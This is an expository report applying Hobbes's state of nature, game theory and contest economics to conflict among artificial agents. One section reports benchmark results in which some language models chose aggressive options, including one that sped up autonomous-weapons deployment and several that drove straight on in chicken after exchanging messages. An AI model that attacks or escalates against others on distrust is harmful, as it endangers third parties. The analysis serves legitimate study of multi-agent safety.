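# The Hobbesian State of Nature Among Artificial Agents: Conflict, Coalitions and the Emergence of Institutions

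## Hobbes's argument and the terms needed to apply it to machines

In political philosophy, a state of nature, or anarchy, is a situation in which no agent or body can enforce agreements on all the others. Its best-known theorist, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), lived through the English Civil War. He concluded that people with no common power over them are in a condition of war, which they can leave only by submitting to a sovereign, a single ruler or body that can enforce rules on everyone else. Scholars of international relations applied the argument to states, which have no government above them, and some computer scientists now apply it to software. If artificial agents share scarce resources and nobody can hold them to their agreements, they may fight, fall under the strongest group among them, or build institutions that keep the peace. An institution here means a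 set of common rules and a means of applying them, whether a ruler, a voting body or shared punishment.

### The argument of *Leviathan*, chapters 13 to 17

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but no difference is large enough for one person to claim a benefit that another could not claim as well. This equality gives people roughly equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Anyone who plants or builds must therefore expect others to come "with forces united" and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or liberty too. Whoever takes the land then faces the same danger from others.

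Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he means distrust, makes them attack for safety. Because a neighbour may strike first, the most reasonable precaution is to master as many others as possible until no remaining power is a threat. If even a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, those who would happily stay within modest bounds must expand too, because they could not survive for long on defence alone. The third cause, glory, makes people attack for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

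Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be willing to fight and nobody has any assurance to the contrary. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days, not a shower or two. Two armed neighbours who have never exchanged a blow can therefore be at war. Most of the losses he lists come from this insecurity rather than from wounds. People don't work hard when they can't be sure of keeping what they produce, so there is no farming, shipping, large building or learning, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

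Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in a state of nature. He offered more limited evidence: people lock their doors even where there are laws and armed officers; formerly peaceful countries sink into civil war; some peoples of America, he supposed, had no government beyond small families; and kings keep forts, guns and spies on one another's frontiers. The kings are an awkward example, as Hobbes partly admitted, because they are in a state of nature with one another but their subjects can still work and trade, and so avoid the misery he describes. How bad a state of nature is therefore depends on whether its members are single persons or large organised groups.

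In chapters 14 and 15, Hobbes explains why the parties cannot simply promise to stop fighting. With no common power, each has a right to anything that might help to preserve life, "even to one another's body". Each has reason to seek peace and give up this unlimited right, but only if others will do the same. If two parties agree that each will do something later, Hobbes holds that any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. (He does argue against the "fool", who would break any promise whenever doing so pays, even after the other side has kept its part.) Promises become dependable only once some power can impose a punishment greater than the benefit of breaking them.

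In chapter 17, Hobbes rejects remedies short of a sovereign. A small alliance does not give security, because a few extra fighters are enough to give the other side the advantage and encourage it to attack. A large crowd also fails if its members each follow their own judgement, since they get in one another's way and a few people who agree can beat them. An alliance for a single war falls apart when the common enemy is gone. Hobbes concludes that everyone must confer their strength on one man or one assembly, each person saying to every other, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself to this man", on condition that the others do likewise.

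Hobbes gives "authorise" a technical sense in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. A representative is an actor, and whoever owns the representative's deeds is the author of those deeds, bound by them as if he had done them himself. A multitude becomes one person only by having one representative. Its unity lies in that representative, the ruler, since the subjects go on disagreeing.

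### Equality as a claim about coalitions

Hobbes's equality premise is that the weakest can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. He does not claim that people are about equally strong, though readers often take him to. Secret machination is stealth, which can work because even the strongest person has to sleep. Confederacy is a coalition, a set of agents that pool their power against others. Power here means the ability to win a fight, as distinct from the ability to produce.

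The second route assumes a lot, as a small example shows. Suppose five agents have power 5, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and power adds up when agents join forces. The three agents of power 2 can together beat the strongest, 6 to 5, so nobody is safe and Hobbes's equality holds despite the unequal numbers. If the strongest agent had power 10, the others would have only 7 combined, and equality would fail unless stealth still worked. It also fails in the first case if the weaker agents cannot find one another, cannot trust one another, or do not see that they share a danger. Equality in this sense depends on the whole group and its ability to combine, so comparing agents two at a time cannot show whether it holds.

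Agents can combine to attack as well as to protect themselves. Three agents who can bring down the strongest can also rob a fourth, and would then be a dominant coalition, meaning a group strong enough to impose its will on everyone outside it. Hobbes's invaders come with forces united, but he says little about which groups will form or how they will divide what they take.

Two further passages complicate the premise. In chapter 14 Hobbes remarks that before there is a government, people can discern an inequality of power only by the outcome of battle. Even a real difference in strength may therefore fail to deter the weaker side, because it does not know that it is weaker. In chapter 15 he argues that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, and so "such equality must be admitted". This argument about bargaining does not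 require equal power, but it holds only as long as those who think themselves equal can make trouble for the rest if they are refused equal terms.

### Agreement and conquest

Hobbes describes two ways to get a sovereign. In a commonwealth by institution, people agree among themselves to submit to someone. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to someone who has conquered them or already has their lives in his power. According to his chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, the only difference is that subjects fear one another in the first case and the ruler in the second. The ruler has the same rights in both. Hobbes insists that even after a conquest, the obligation comes from the promise of the defeated, not from the victory. A captive in chains owes nothing and may justly kill his captor, but he becomes a subject once he promises obedience in return for life and bodily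 liberty and the victor trusts him with that liberty.

In Hobbes's account, then, conquest involves some consent, but agreement also involves a good deal of force. In Chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, the majority chooses the sovereign. Whoever voted against the choice must accept it or remain in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice. The same applies to a person who never joined the assembly and was never asked for consent. To a dissenter, a majority that has just agreed on a ruler looks much like a conquering coalition.

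The sovereign makes no promise in either founding agreement by which subjects could later judge him. Hobbes reasons that if subjects and ruler disagreed about whether the ruler had broken such a promise, no judge would stand above them, and the dispute would be settled by force again. Subjects are obliged to obey only while the ruler can protect them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. Hobbes says little about why a ruler with unlimited authority would not plunder his subjects, beyond remarking that a ruler's own strength consists in their vigour.

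### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us ask exactly what keeps the parties at war. Most of the analysis here uses two small games. The payoffs below come from *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis that applied Hobbes to learning programs. The labels "keep the peace" and "attack" replace the usual "cooperate" and "defect". In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the agent choosing the column.

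The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep the peace | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent keeps the peace, an agent gets 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the other attacks, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Each therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and both get 1 when they could have had 3 each. Mutual attack is the game's only equilibrium (in full, Nash equilibrium), which is a combination of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

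The stag hunt, or assurance game, goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert the other to chase a hare. The payoffs are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the two highest are swapped, so each hunter does better by catching the stag together than by deserting a partner who keeps hunting it.

| Stag hunt | Keep the peace | Attack |
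|---|---|---|
| **Keep the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Attack** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual peace and mutual attack are both equilibria, and both agents prefer peace. They can still end up fighting if neither is sure enough that the other will keep the peace. Let *p* be the chance that the other agent does. Keeping the peace is then worth 4*p* on average, and attacking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so peace is the better choice only if *p* is more than one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a version in which the lone hunter gets 3 whatever the other does, and there *p* has to be more than three quarters.

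Scholars have not settled whether Hobbes described a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Long follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in choosing the stag hunt, and some of the text supports that choice. Hobbes tells people to lay down their right to everything if others will, which is sensible advice in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. However, he also claims that agreements are void when one side must perform first. If the agents move in turn in a stag hunt, the second gets 4 by keeping the peace after the first has done so and only 3 by attacking, so the first can safely begin. In a prisoner's dilemma the second gets 4 by attacking, and the first to perform does "betray himself to his enemy", as Hobbes says. His claim therefore needs either the prisoner's dilemma or a first mover who cannot tell which game the other is playing. Some scholars instead attribute the conflict to shortsightedness,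 or to the passions of a proud minority, rather than to a game that traps rational agents.

In a stag hunt, believable information about the other side's intentions may be enough to bring peace, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma such information does not help, and something has to change the payoffs, as Hobbes's sovereign does. Attacking gives an agent 1 more than peace in either column of the first table, so any certain punishment greater than 1 makes peace the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a penalty of 2, attacking a peaceful agent yields 2 instead of 4, less than the 3 from peace.

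Agents who expect to meet again have future rounds to consider as well as the current one. The weight they give those rounds depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff today. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and a steady 3 per period, starting today and continuing forever, is worth 3 divided by (1 − 0.9), which is 30. At 0.1, the same stream is worth only about 3.3, hardly more than the first payoff alone. Nash pointed out in the early 1950s that a fixed chance of the game ending after each round has the same effect as discounting, so an agent that may not play another round will act like an impatient one.

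### Artificial agents and Hobbes's premises

In this report, an artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The term covers programs trained to play a game, AI systems more capable than any that now exist, and language-model agents, which are large language models run in a loop with an assigned goal, a memory and a set of actions. An agent need not be conscious or have feelings. Hobbes might have accepted this usage, since in the introduction to *Leviathan* he asks why we should not say that automata, engines that move by springs and wheels as a watch does, have "an artificial life".

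Long argued that Hobbes's picture of human nature fits such programs strikingly well, and others have since made Hobbesian worlds for language models, among them Dai, Yang and colleagues in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024). Long's agents used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent pursues its own reward and has no conscience or family feeling to hold it back. Every agent can also run the same code, which makes them equal. Long's agents fit Hobbes's picture because he built them that way, but for artificial agents in general, at least four of the premises are open questions.

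The first term is equality. Copies of one program are as equal as agents can be, while a small model and a leading laboratory's best system may differ more in ability than any two people. Could enough weak agents still endanger a strong one, by stealth or by joining forces, and could either side predict the outcome before a fight?

Hobbes puts fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace, and he relies on it to make punishment effective. To apply his argument to machines, we need to specify what would count as death for a program that its operator can stop, store and start again, and what else a sovereign could threaten to take from an agent if it does not mind being deleted.

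Hobbes's argument also depends on scarcity, since enemies in his account want something they cannot both enjoy. Two agents can each have a copy of the same file, but they cannot both use the same processor at once or spend the same money. Whether the argument applies to artificial agents therefore depends partly on how much of what they want is scarce in this way.

Self-interest is the least clear of the four. The older reading, that Hobbes thought all human action was selfish, has lost most of its supporters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the weaker assumption that people have limited benevolence and are partial to their own side. An artificial agent gets its goals from training and instructions, so it is unclear whether it has a side of its own or takes the side of its developer, its user, or other copies of itself.

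Hobbes also limited who can make a covenant. Animals cannot, because they do not understand speech and so cannot accept a transfer of rights. Inanimate things cannot be "authors", meaning they cannot authorise anyone to act for them. Language-model agents can negotiate, make promises and cast votes in plain English, but Hobbes had no reason to consider whether that is enough to make them authors.

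## Why agents with no enforcer above them attack each other

Since the 1960s, philosophers have looked for a game in which war follows from what Hobbes called diffidence, the distrust that can lead even peace-loving agents to attack one another. Political scientists and economists have also asked why the two sides don't agree to divide the prize instead, since fighting destroys things they both want.

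### Gauthier, Kavka and Hampton

In 1969 the philosopher David Gauthier read the state of nature as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which war follows immediately, and compared it to disarmament between nations. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that fear plays no part in this explanation. An agent in a prisoner's dilemma would attack even a neighbour it knew to be harmless, whereas many of Hobbes's people would happily keep the peace if they could count on others to do the same.

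In the 1980s, Gregory Kavka considered the case where the same parties meet repeatedly, which makes a reputation for keeping the peace valuable. If everyone knows which round is the last, each attacks in that round because there is no later round in which a good reputation would help. Since everyone will attack in the last round anyway, there is no reason to keep the peace in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Without a known last round, peace can be an equilibrium, but so can war and countless mixtures of the two, so the model can't be used to predict which will occur.

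Jean Hampton used this open-ended version in 1986 and argued that fighting breaks out because some people shortsightedly treat each meeting as if it were the only one. On this account, war happens only when somebody misunderstands the game. Schaefer and Sohn find no such claim in Hobbes, who presents striking first as a reasonable precaution. It is also unclear why far-sighted people in Hampton's game would need an absolute sovereign.

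Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, chose the stag hunt instead. This brings fear back into the model, but war is no longer guaranteed, because hunters who can talk or move in turn should find the peaceful equilibrium. Part of the disagreement may arise because most commentators treat pre-emptive violence, the keeping of covenants and the founding of a sovereign as one problem, a habit that Eggers criticises in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*. A prisoner's dilemma may well fit a covenant that one side has already performed, while a stag hunt fits two strangers deciding whether to strike.

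### How a few aggressors set off everyone else

In later models, agents can differ and be unsure whom they are facing. Baliga and Sjöström (2011) give a simple example in *The Hobbesian Trap*. Two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or keep the peace, and each gets a payoff of 0 if both keep the peace. Attacking reduces an agent's payoff by *c*, which varies between agents and is known only to the agent itself. An agent gains *µ* if it attacks a peaceful neighbour and loses *d* if it is peaceful when the neighbour attacks. Baliga and Sjöström treat *µ* as a measure of greed and *d* as a measure of fear, and assume that *d* is larger than *µ*.

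Let *q* be the chance that the neighbour attacks. Attacking is then worth (1 − *q*)*µ* − *c* on average, and keeping the peace is worth −*qd*. Attacking is better whenever

*c* < *µ* + *q*(*d* − *µ*).

Suppose *µ* = 10 and *d* = 110, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 100. Agents whose cost is below 10 attack even a neighbour who is certain to be peaceful. They make up 10% of the population, and everyone knows it. A moderate agent therefore faces at least a 0.1 chance of attack, which raises the right-hand side of the inequality to 20. Agents with costs between 10 and 20 would have left a peaceful neighbour alone, but they now strike first. Attackers then make up 20% of the population, so the threshold rises to 30, and so on. After ten steps everyone attacks, including agents whose cost of attacking is nearly 100 and who would have lost nothing under mutual peace.

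This is the Hobbesian trap. All ten steps happen in the agents' reasoning before anyone moves, so the trap can arise even if no one has ever seen an attack. Making aggressors rarer doesn't necessarily help. With *µ* = 1, only 1% of agents are aggressive by preference, but the chain still reaches everyone in 27 steps.

A smaller *d* reduces the share of agents that attack. If *µ* is 10 and *d* is 60, the threshold rises from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and never passes 20, so only a fifth of agents attack. At *d* = 90 half of them attack, and at 100 or more all of them do. The chain stops short of the whole population only if some agents would rather be attacked than bear the cost of attacking. *d* might be quite small for a program that its operator can restore from a copy.

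Chung (2015), in *Hobbes's State of Nature*, reached a similar result with just two types, modest agents and "dominators" who prefer conquest to peace. As Schaefer and Sohn reconstruct the proof, universal war requires either a substantial share of dominators or agents who put an arbitrarily high value on their own lives. They reject the second condition as a reading of Hobbes, who wrote that the pains of life can lead people to count death among the goods.

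These models assume that agents know how types are distributed and can follow a long chain of reasoning about one another. The agents in *War or peace?* (Vanderschraaf, 2006) need to do neither, and instead adjust their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. Some of the simulated populations settle into peace and others into war, depending on where they start, but a small percentage of dominators can be enough to teach the moderates to strike first. Vanderschraaf concluded that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances, though in his model it never breaks out without dominators. Schaefer and Sohn derive war without dominators by assuming that agents care how much they have compared with others, and are unsure how much others care about this. A program rewarded for outscoring its rivals would have such preferences by design.

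Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which free, non-binding talk can keep the peace if *µ* is small, even though every agent wants its neighbour to be peaceful and so has a reason to profess peace. Each agent says either "hawk" or "dove". The most peaceable agents say "dove", and so do the most aggressive, who want to catch their neighbours off guard. Agents in between, who attack readily but only out of fear, say "hawk". They accept a higher risk of a fight in exchange for knowing what is coming. Two agents that say "hawk" leave each other alone, but an agent that says "hawk" and one that says "dove" fight. Because the nervous agents have identified themselves, they no longer spread fear among those who said "dove", and the peaceable ones can risk peace. When *µ* is small, almost everyone is peaceable, so the chance of peace comes close to 1.

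### Fearon's bargaining range

In the trap, agents can only attack or refrain. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, let them bargain. He thought that the lack of anything to prevent war under anarchy does not explain why war happens, because both sides know they will lose something by fighting and so have a reason to look for a settlement.

An agent's conflict cost is everything it loses because of fighting or arming. Its fighting value is what it expects to get by fighting, minus that cost. Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1, A wins a fight with probability *p*, and their conflict costs are *c*A and *c*B. A's fighting value is *p* − *c*A, so A prefers any larger share to war. B's is 1 − *p* − *c*B, so B prefers war only if A's share is more than *p* + *c*B. Every split that gives A between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B is therefore better than war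 for both. The width of this range is *c*A + *c*B, so a split that both prefer to war exists whenever this sum is greater than zero.

Suppose agents A and B can fight over a prize worth 100. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting costs each of them 15. Fighting is then worth 45 to A and 25 to B on average, so both prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 75. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 65 and 95 but stays just as wide. Unequal power changes how much each agent gets, but it doesn't by itself give either a reason to fight.

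Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Under these assumptions, rational agents go to war only if something stops them from finding a split that both prefer to war, or from keeping to it.

### What defeats a split

Disagreement about strength can leave no split that both agents would accept. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.8, A will not take less than 45 and B will not take less than 65, a total of 110 when the prize is 100. Fearon points out that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by appearing stronger or more willing to fight than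 it is, so neither can take the other's word.

The risk of war depends heavily on what the secret is about, and *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys the results for each case. Suppose two agents dispute a prize worth 100. Both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6, but only B knows whether fighting would cost it 15 or 35. Fighting is therefore worth 25 or 5 to B, and we assume it is worth 45 to A. If A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can offer 25, which B will certainly accept, and keep 75. It can also offer 5, which B will accept only if its cost is high. If A puts the chance of that at 0.7, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 45 = 80 on average, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 30% risk of war. This risk comes from the bargaining procedure. If a mediator proposed 60 for A and 40 for B, both would accept, whatever B's cost.

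No procedure can guarantee peace when only B knows how strong it is and the gap between its possible strengths is large enough. Suppose B is strong with probability 0.25, in which case it wins a fight 85% of the time, and is otherwise weak and wins 25% of the time. A's overall chance of winning is still 0.6, and its fighting value is still 45. A strong B will not settle for less than 70. If B could get 70 without risk by claiming to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim, and A would be left with at most 30, which is less than the 45 it expects from fighting. Weak agents can be kept from bluffing only if large demands carry a risk of war. By the formula in the survey, the chance of war in this example is at least 10%, however the two negotiate and even if they can sign a binding treaty.

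A large enough advantage from striking first causes war even when nobody has a secret. If striking first adds 0.2 to an agent's chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth 65 to A and 45 to B. These add up to 110, so any division of 100 leaves at least one of them better off attacking. With costs of 15 each, no division satisfies both agents once the advantage exceeds 0.15. Both would still prefer a reasonable split to war, but they face a commitment problem, in which a mutually beneficial agreement fails because a party will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. An expected shift in power can produce the same problem.

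Fearon found indivisible prizes a less convincing explanation for war. Rivals can compensate each other, take turns, as two programs that need the same processor might, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Drawing lots, however, brings back the commitment problem. In the running example, a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6 is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, more than war is worth to either. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while fighting is still worth 25 to it. B will respect the result only if someone forces it to, or if its conflict cost is more than 40.

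### What language models choose

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models on games of this kind. They had GPT-5.1 search the 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository for risks that involve several parties acting strategically. GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each suitable pairing of a risk with one of six symmetric two-player games, and filtered the results down to 1,535 scenarios. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

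The set includes 490 prisoner's dilemma scenarios, 317 stag hunts and 379 games of chicken. Chicken is modelled on two drivers speeding towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is the worst result for both. In the main test, each model played both sides, and Cobben and colleagues counted how often the result had the highest total payoff.

| Share of best joint results | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | All six games |
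|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% | 61% |

The stag hunt column is the most relevant to Hobbes's argument because greed can't explain an attack there. Attacking a peaceful partner yields a lower payoff than keeping the peace, so an attack must come from distrust or a misreading of the game. The average failure rate in stag hunts was 43%. GPT-5.2 did worse in them than in prisoner's dilemmas, the reverse of what the payoffs suggest.

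The wording of the story seems to matter as much as the incentives. When Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint result in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken less often, by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models chose the equilibrium, mutual attack, about 91% of the time. A model's restraint in a realistic story is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if given only the payoffs.

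A one-shot prompt can show a model's opening move and how easily a change of wording alters it, but not whether the model would retaliate, forgive or build a reputation, since there is no next round. The games are symmetric, so no party is stronger than another, and the model loses nothing if its side does badly. A single attack in a prisoner's dilemma also doesn't show whether the motive was greed or fear. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and providers had withdrawn two of the tested models before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs.

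The differences between models may matter more than the average. Rates of mutual peace in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2% to 98%, so an agent that meets an unknown model has little idea what to expect, and this kind of uncertainty starts the Hobbesian trap. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, results were 6 points worse on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

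### When anarchy stays peaceful

Hobbes's conclusion that anarchy leads to war needs more than the absence of a sovereign, as Fearon's example shows. If both agents know that A wins 60% of the time and striking first brings no advantage, they can keep to a split of 60 to 40 without an enforcer. Fighting costs each side 15, so attacking would leave A with 45 on average and B with 25, and both do better by keeping to the split. Baliga and Sjöström's survey confirms that this holds even when each side's cost of fighting is private.

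Without an enforcer, war becomes more likely in the models as the first-strike advantage grows relative to the cost of fighting, as agents know less about one another's strength, and as a surprise attack does more damage to its victim. It also becomes more likely when more agents prefer conquest to peace, when the prize is hard to divide or compensate for, or when agents who meet repeatedly place little value on future payoffs (a low discount factor). None of these conditions is a fixed feature of artificial agents, and a designer could change several of them.

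A higher conflict cost widens the range of splits both agents would accept, which should favour peace, but it also makes grabbing more tempting. If A can seize part of the prize and make its claim irrevocable before B responds, B will accept any share at least as large as what it would expect to get by fighting. With a conflict cost of 15, B will accept as little as 25; with a cost of 30, it will accept as little as 10. A therefore gains more from a successful grab when the conflict cost is higher, and B has the same incentive. If both try it and each independently has an even chance of succeeding, they end up with incompatible claims, and go to war, a quarter of the time.

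In *The strategy and technology of conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) found that conflict does not always become less likely as fighting becomes more harmful to those involved. When fighting does them little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, the situation resembles a stag hunt, and a frightened agent attacks. Otherwise it resembles chicken, and a frightened agent backs down. Reassurance therefore calms the opponent in a stag hunt but can embolden it in chicken. Cobben and colleagues saw this in six of their models. When the players could exchange non-binding messages before a game of chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 26%, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight on.

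## What a standing conflict costs its members

Fearon takes each side's chance of winning as given and counts only the losses from a fight. But agents also have to spend resources on the strength that gives them that chance, even in years when nobody attacks, as Hobbes's kings do on their forts and spies. An institution that kept the peace could save them some or all of this spending, so we need to know how large it is.

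### How much of the prize the contestants burn

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The most widely used one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 described rivals bidding for a political favour. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that battles, lawsuits, election campaigns and rivalry between siblings have the same structure. In Tullock's formula, an agent that spends *x* against *n* − 1 rivals, each spending *y*, wins with probability

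*x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ).

The exponent *r* measures how decisive the contest is, or how much a lead in effort helps. An agent that puts in twice as much effort as its only rival wins 59% of the time if *r* is 0.5, 67% if *r* is 1 and 80% if *r* is 2. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain in *Economics of Conflict* (2006) that luck matters less as *r* rises.

Suppose the prize is worth *V* and nobody gets any effort back, win or lose. An agent's average payoff is then *V* times its chance of winning, minus *x*. It should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which happens when

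*rV*(*n* − 1)*x*ʳ⁻¹*y*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ)² = 1.

If identical agents all spend the same amount, *y* equals *x* and the condition shrinks to *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each agent therefore spends *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and all of them together spend

*r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

If the prize is worth 100 and *r* = 1, two agents spend 25 each, so half the prize's value is lost. Each wins half the time and nets 25 on average, compared with 50 if they had split the prize evenly without arming. Ten agents spend 9 each, which wastes 90% of the value and leaves each with an average of 1 instead of 10.

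Larger groups waste more because, at *r* = 1, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Each added unit of effort makes every earlier unit count for less, including the agent's own. This offsets more of the gain for an agent that supplies half the total than for one that supplies a tenth, so the agent with the smaller share has more reason to keep adding effort.

The formula holds for identical agents who choose once and simultaneously, care only about their average gain, and have at least the amount it gives. It also requires *r* to be no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two agents and about 1.11 for ten. Above that limit, the agents' combined spending under the formula would exceed the value of the prize, and any one of them would do better to spend nothing. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994)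 shows that two agents above the limit choose their spending at random. Their combined spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average, and it equals that value on average if they can vary their spending in arbitrarily small steps.

Human subjects come fairly close to these predictions. Baye and colleagues re-examined a 1989 experiment in which Millner and Pratt had people compete for a prize worth 8 dollars. With *r* = 1, the contestants together spent the equivalent of 56% of its value, against a predicted 50%. With *r* = 3, they spent 84%, far less than the 150% the formula gives when applied outside its range. Dickson says overspending is routine in such experiments and argues that the small stakes of a laboratory could explain it, since an extra dollar matters less to someone competing for a fortune.

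Agents with other goals or beliefs can expend more effort than the formula predicts. If each agent maximises its lead over its rivals instead of its own payoff, the same kind of calculation gives an effort of *rV*/*n* each, or *rV* in total. With *r* = 1, total effort therefore equals the full value of the prize, however many agents compete. Selection can produce agents like this, because in a small population whoever beats the others survives, even if everyone does badly. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* (2018) reports more effort under such selection than in the ordinary equilibrium, and sometimes more than the prize is worth. Overconfidence can also raise effort. The contestants in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) overestimate how much their own effort matters, and more of them enter as a result. Past a certain point, though, further overconfidence reduces their effort.

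A large and varied group also may not find an equilibrium at all. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) lets each contestant have its own productivity and value of *r*. If many of the *r* values lie in a middle range, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomising exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

### When one agent fights better

When one of two agents is the better fighter, each unit of its effort counts *a* times as much as its rival's. With *r* = 1, if the strong agent spends *x* and the weak one spends *y*, the strong one wins with probability *ax*/(*ax* + *y*). The strong agent stops adding effort when *aVy*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1, and the weak one when *aVx*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so the two spend the same amount, *aV*/(1 + *a*)².

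At *a* = 4, each agent spends 16% of the prize's value, so together they waste 32%. The strong agent wins 80% of the time and nets 64% of the prize's value on average, while the weak agent wins 20% of the time and nets 4%.

| Strong agent's advantage (*a*) | Each spends | Total burned | Strong agent nets | Weak agent nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
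| 4 | 16% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 9 | 9% | 18% | 81% | 1% |

Inequality in fighting ability reduces waste, because neither side gains much by spending heavily on a contest whose result is nearly certain, but it also leaves the weaker agent with very little. Low waste therefore doesn't show that the members of a state of nature fare well. In the last row, the two agents keep 82% of the prize between them, but the stronger one has almost all of it.

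Dari-Mattiacci (2013) distinguishes a contestant's strength from its motivation, which is how much it values the prize, and its cunning, which is its bargaining power if the two can trade the prize afterwards. The finding that inequality lowers waste may also fail when the contest repeats. In Mehlum's (2011) model, incumbents and challengers can change places, and unequal power may then make conflict more severe. The agents are fighting over both this round's prize and the advantage in the next round, so they have more reason to fight when that advantage is larger.

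### Contests in which an unarmed agent keeps something

Under Tullock's formula, total disarmament is never an equilibrium. If nobody else spends anything, an agent that spends a penny wins the whole prize for certain. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw, since peace and surrender do occur, and proposed a formula in which the result depends on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio. The first agent's chance of winning is then

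1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*y* − *x*))),

where *k* determines how much a given lead is worth. An agent that spends nothing against a rival spending 50 still keeps about 12% if *k* is 0.04.

Mutual disarmament is now an equilibrium as long as *kV* is no greater than 4. With *k* = 0.04 and a prize of 100, the first unit of effort adds only one unit to an agent's winnings and later units add less, so both agents stay unarmed and get 50 each. One-sided submission is also possible. If one agent values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, the first puts in about 66 units of effort and takes 93% of the prize. The second puts in none, because it does better by accepting the remaining 7% than by resisting.

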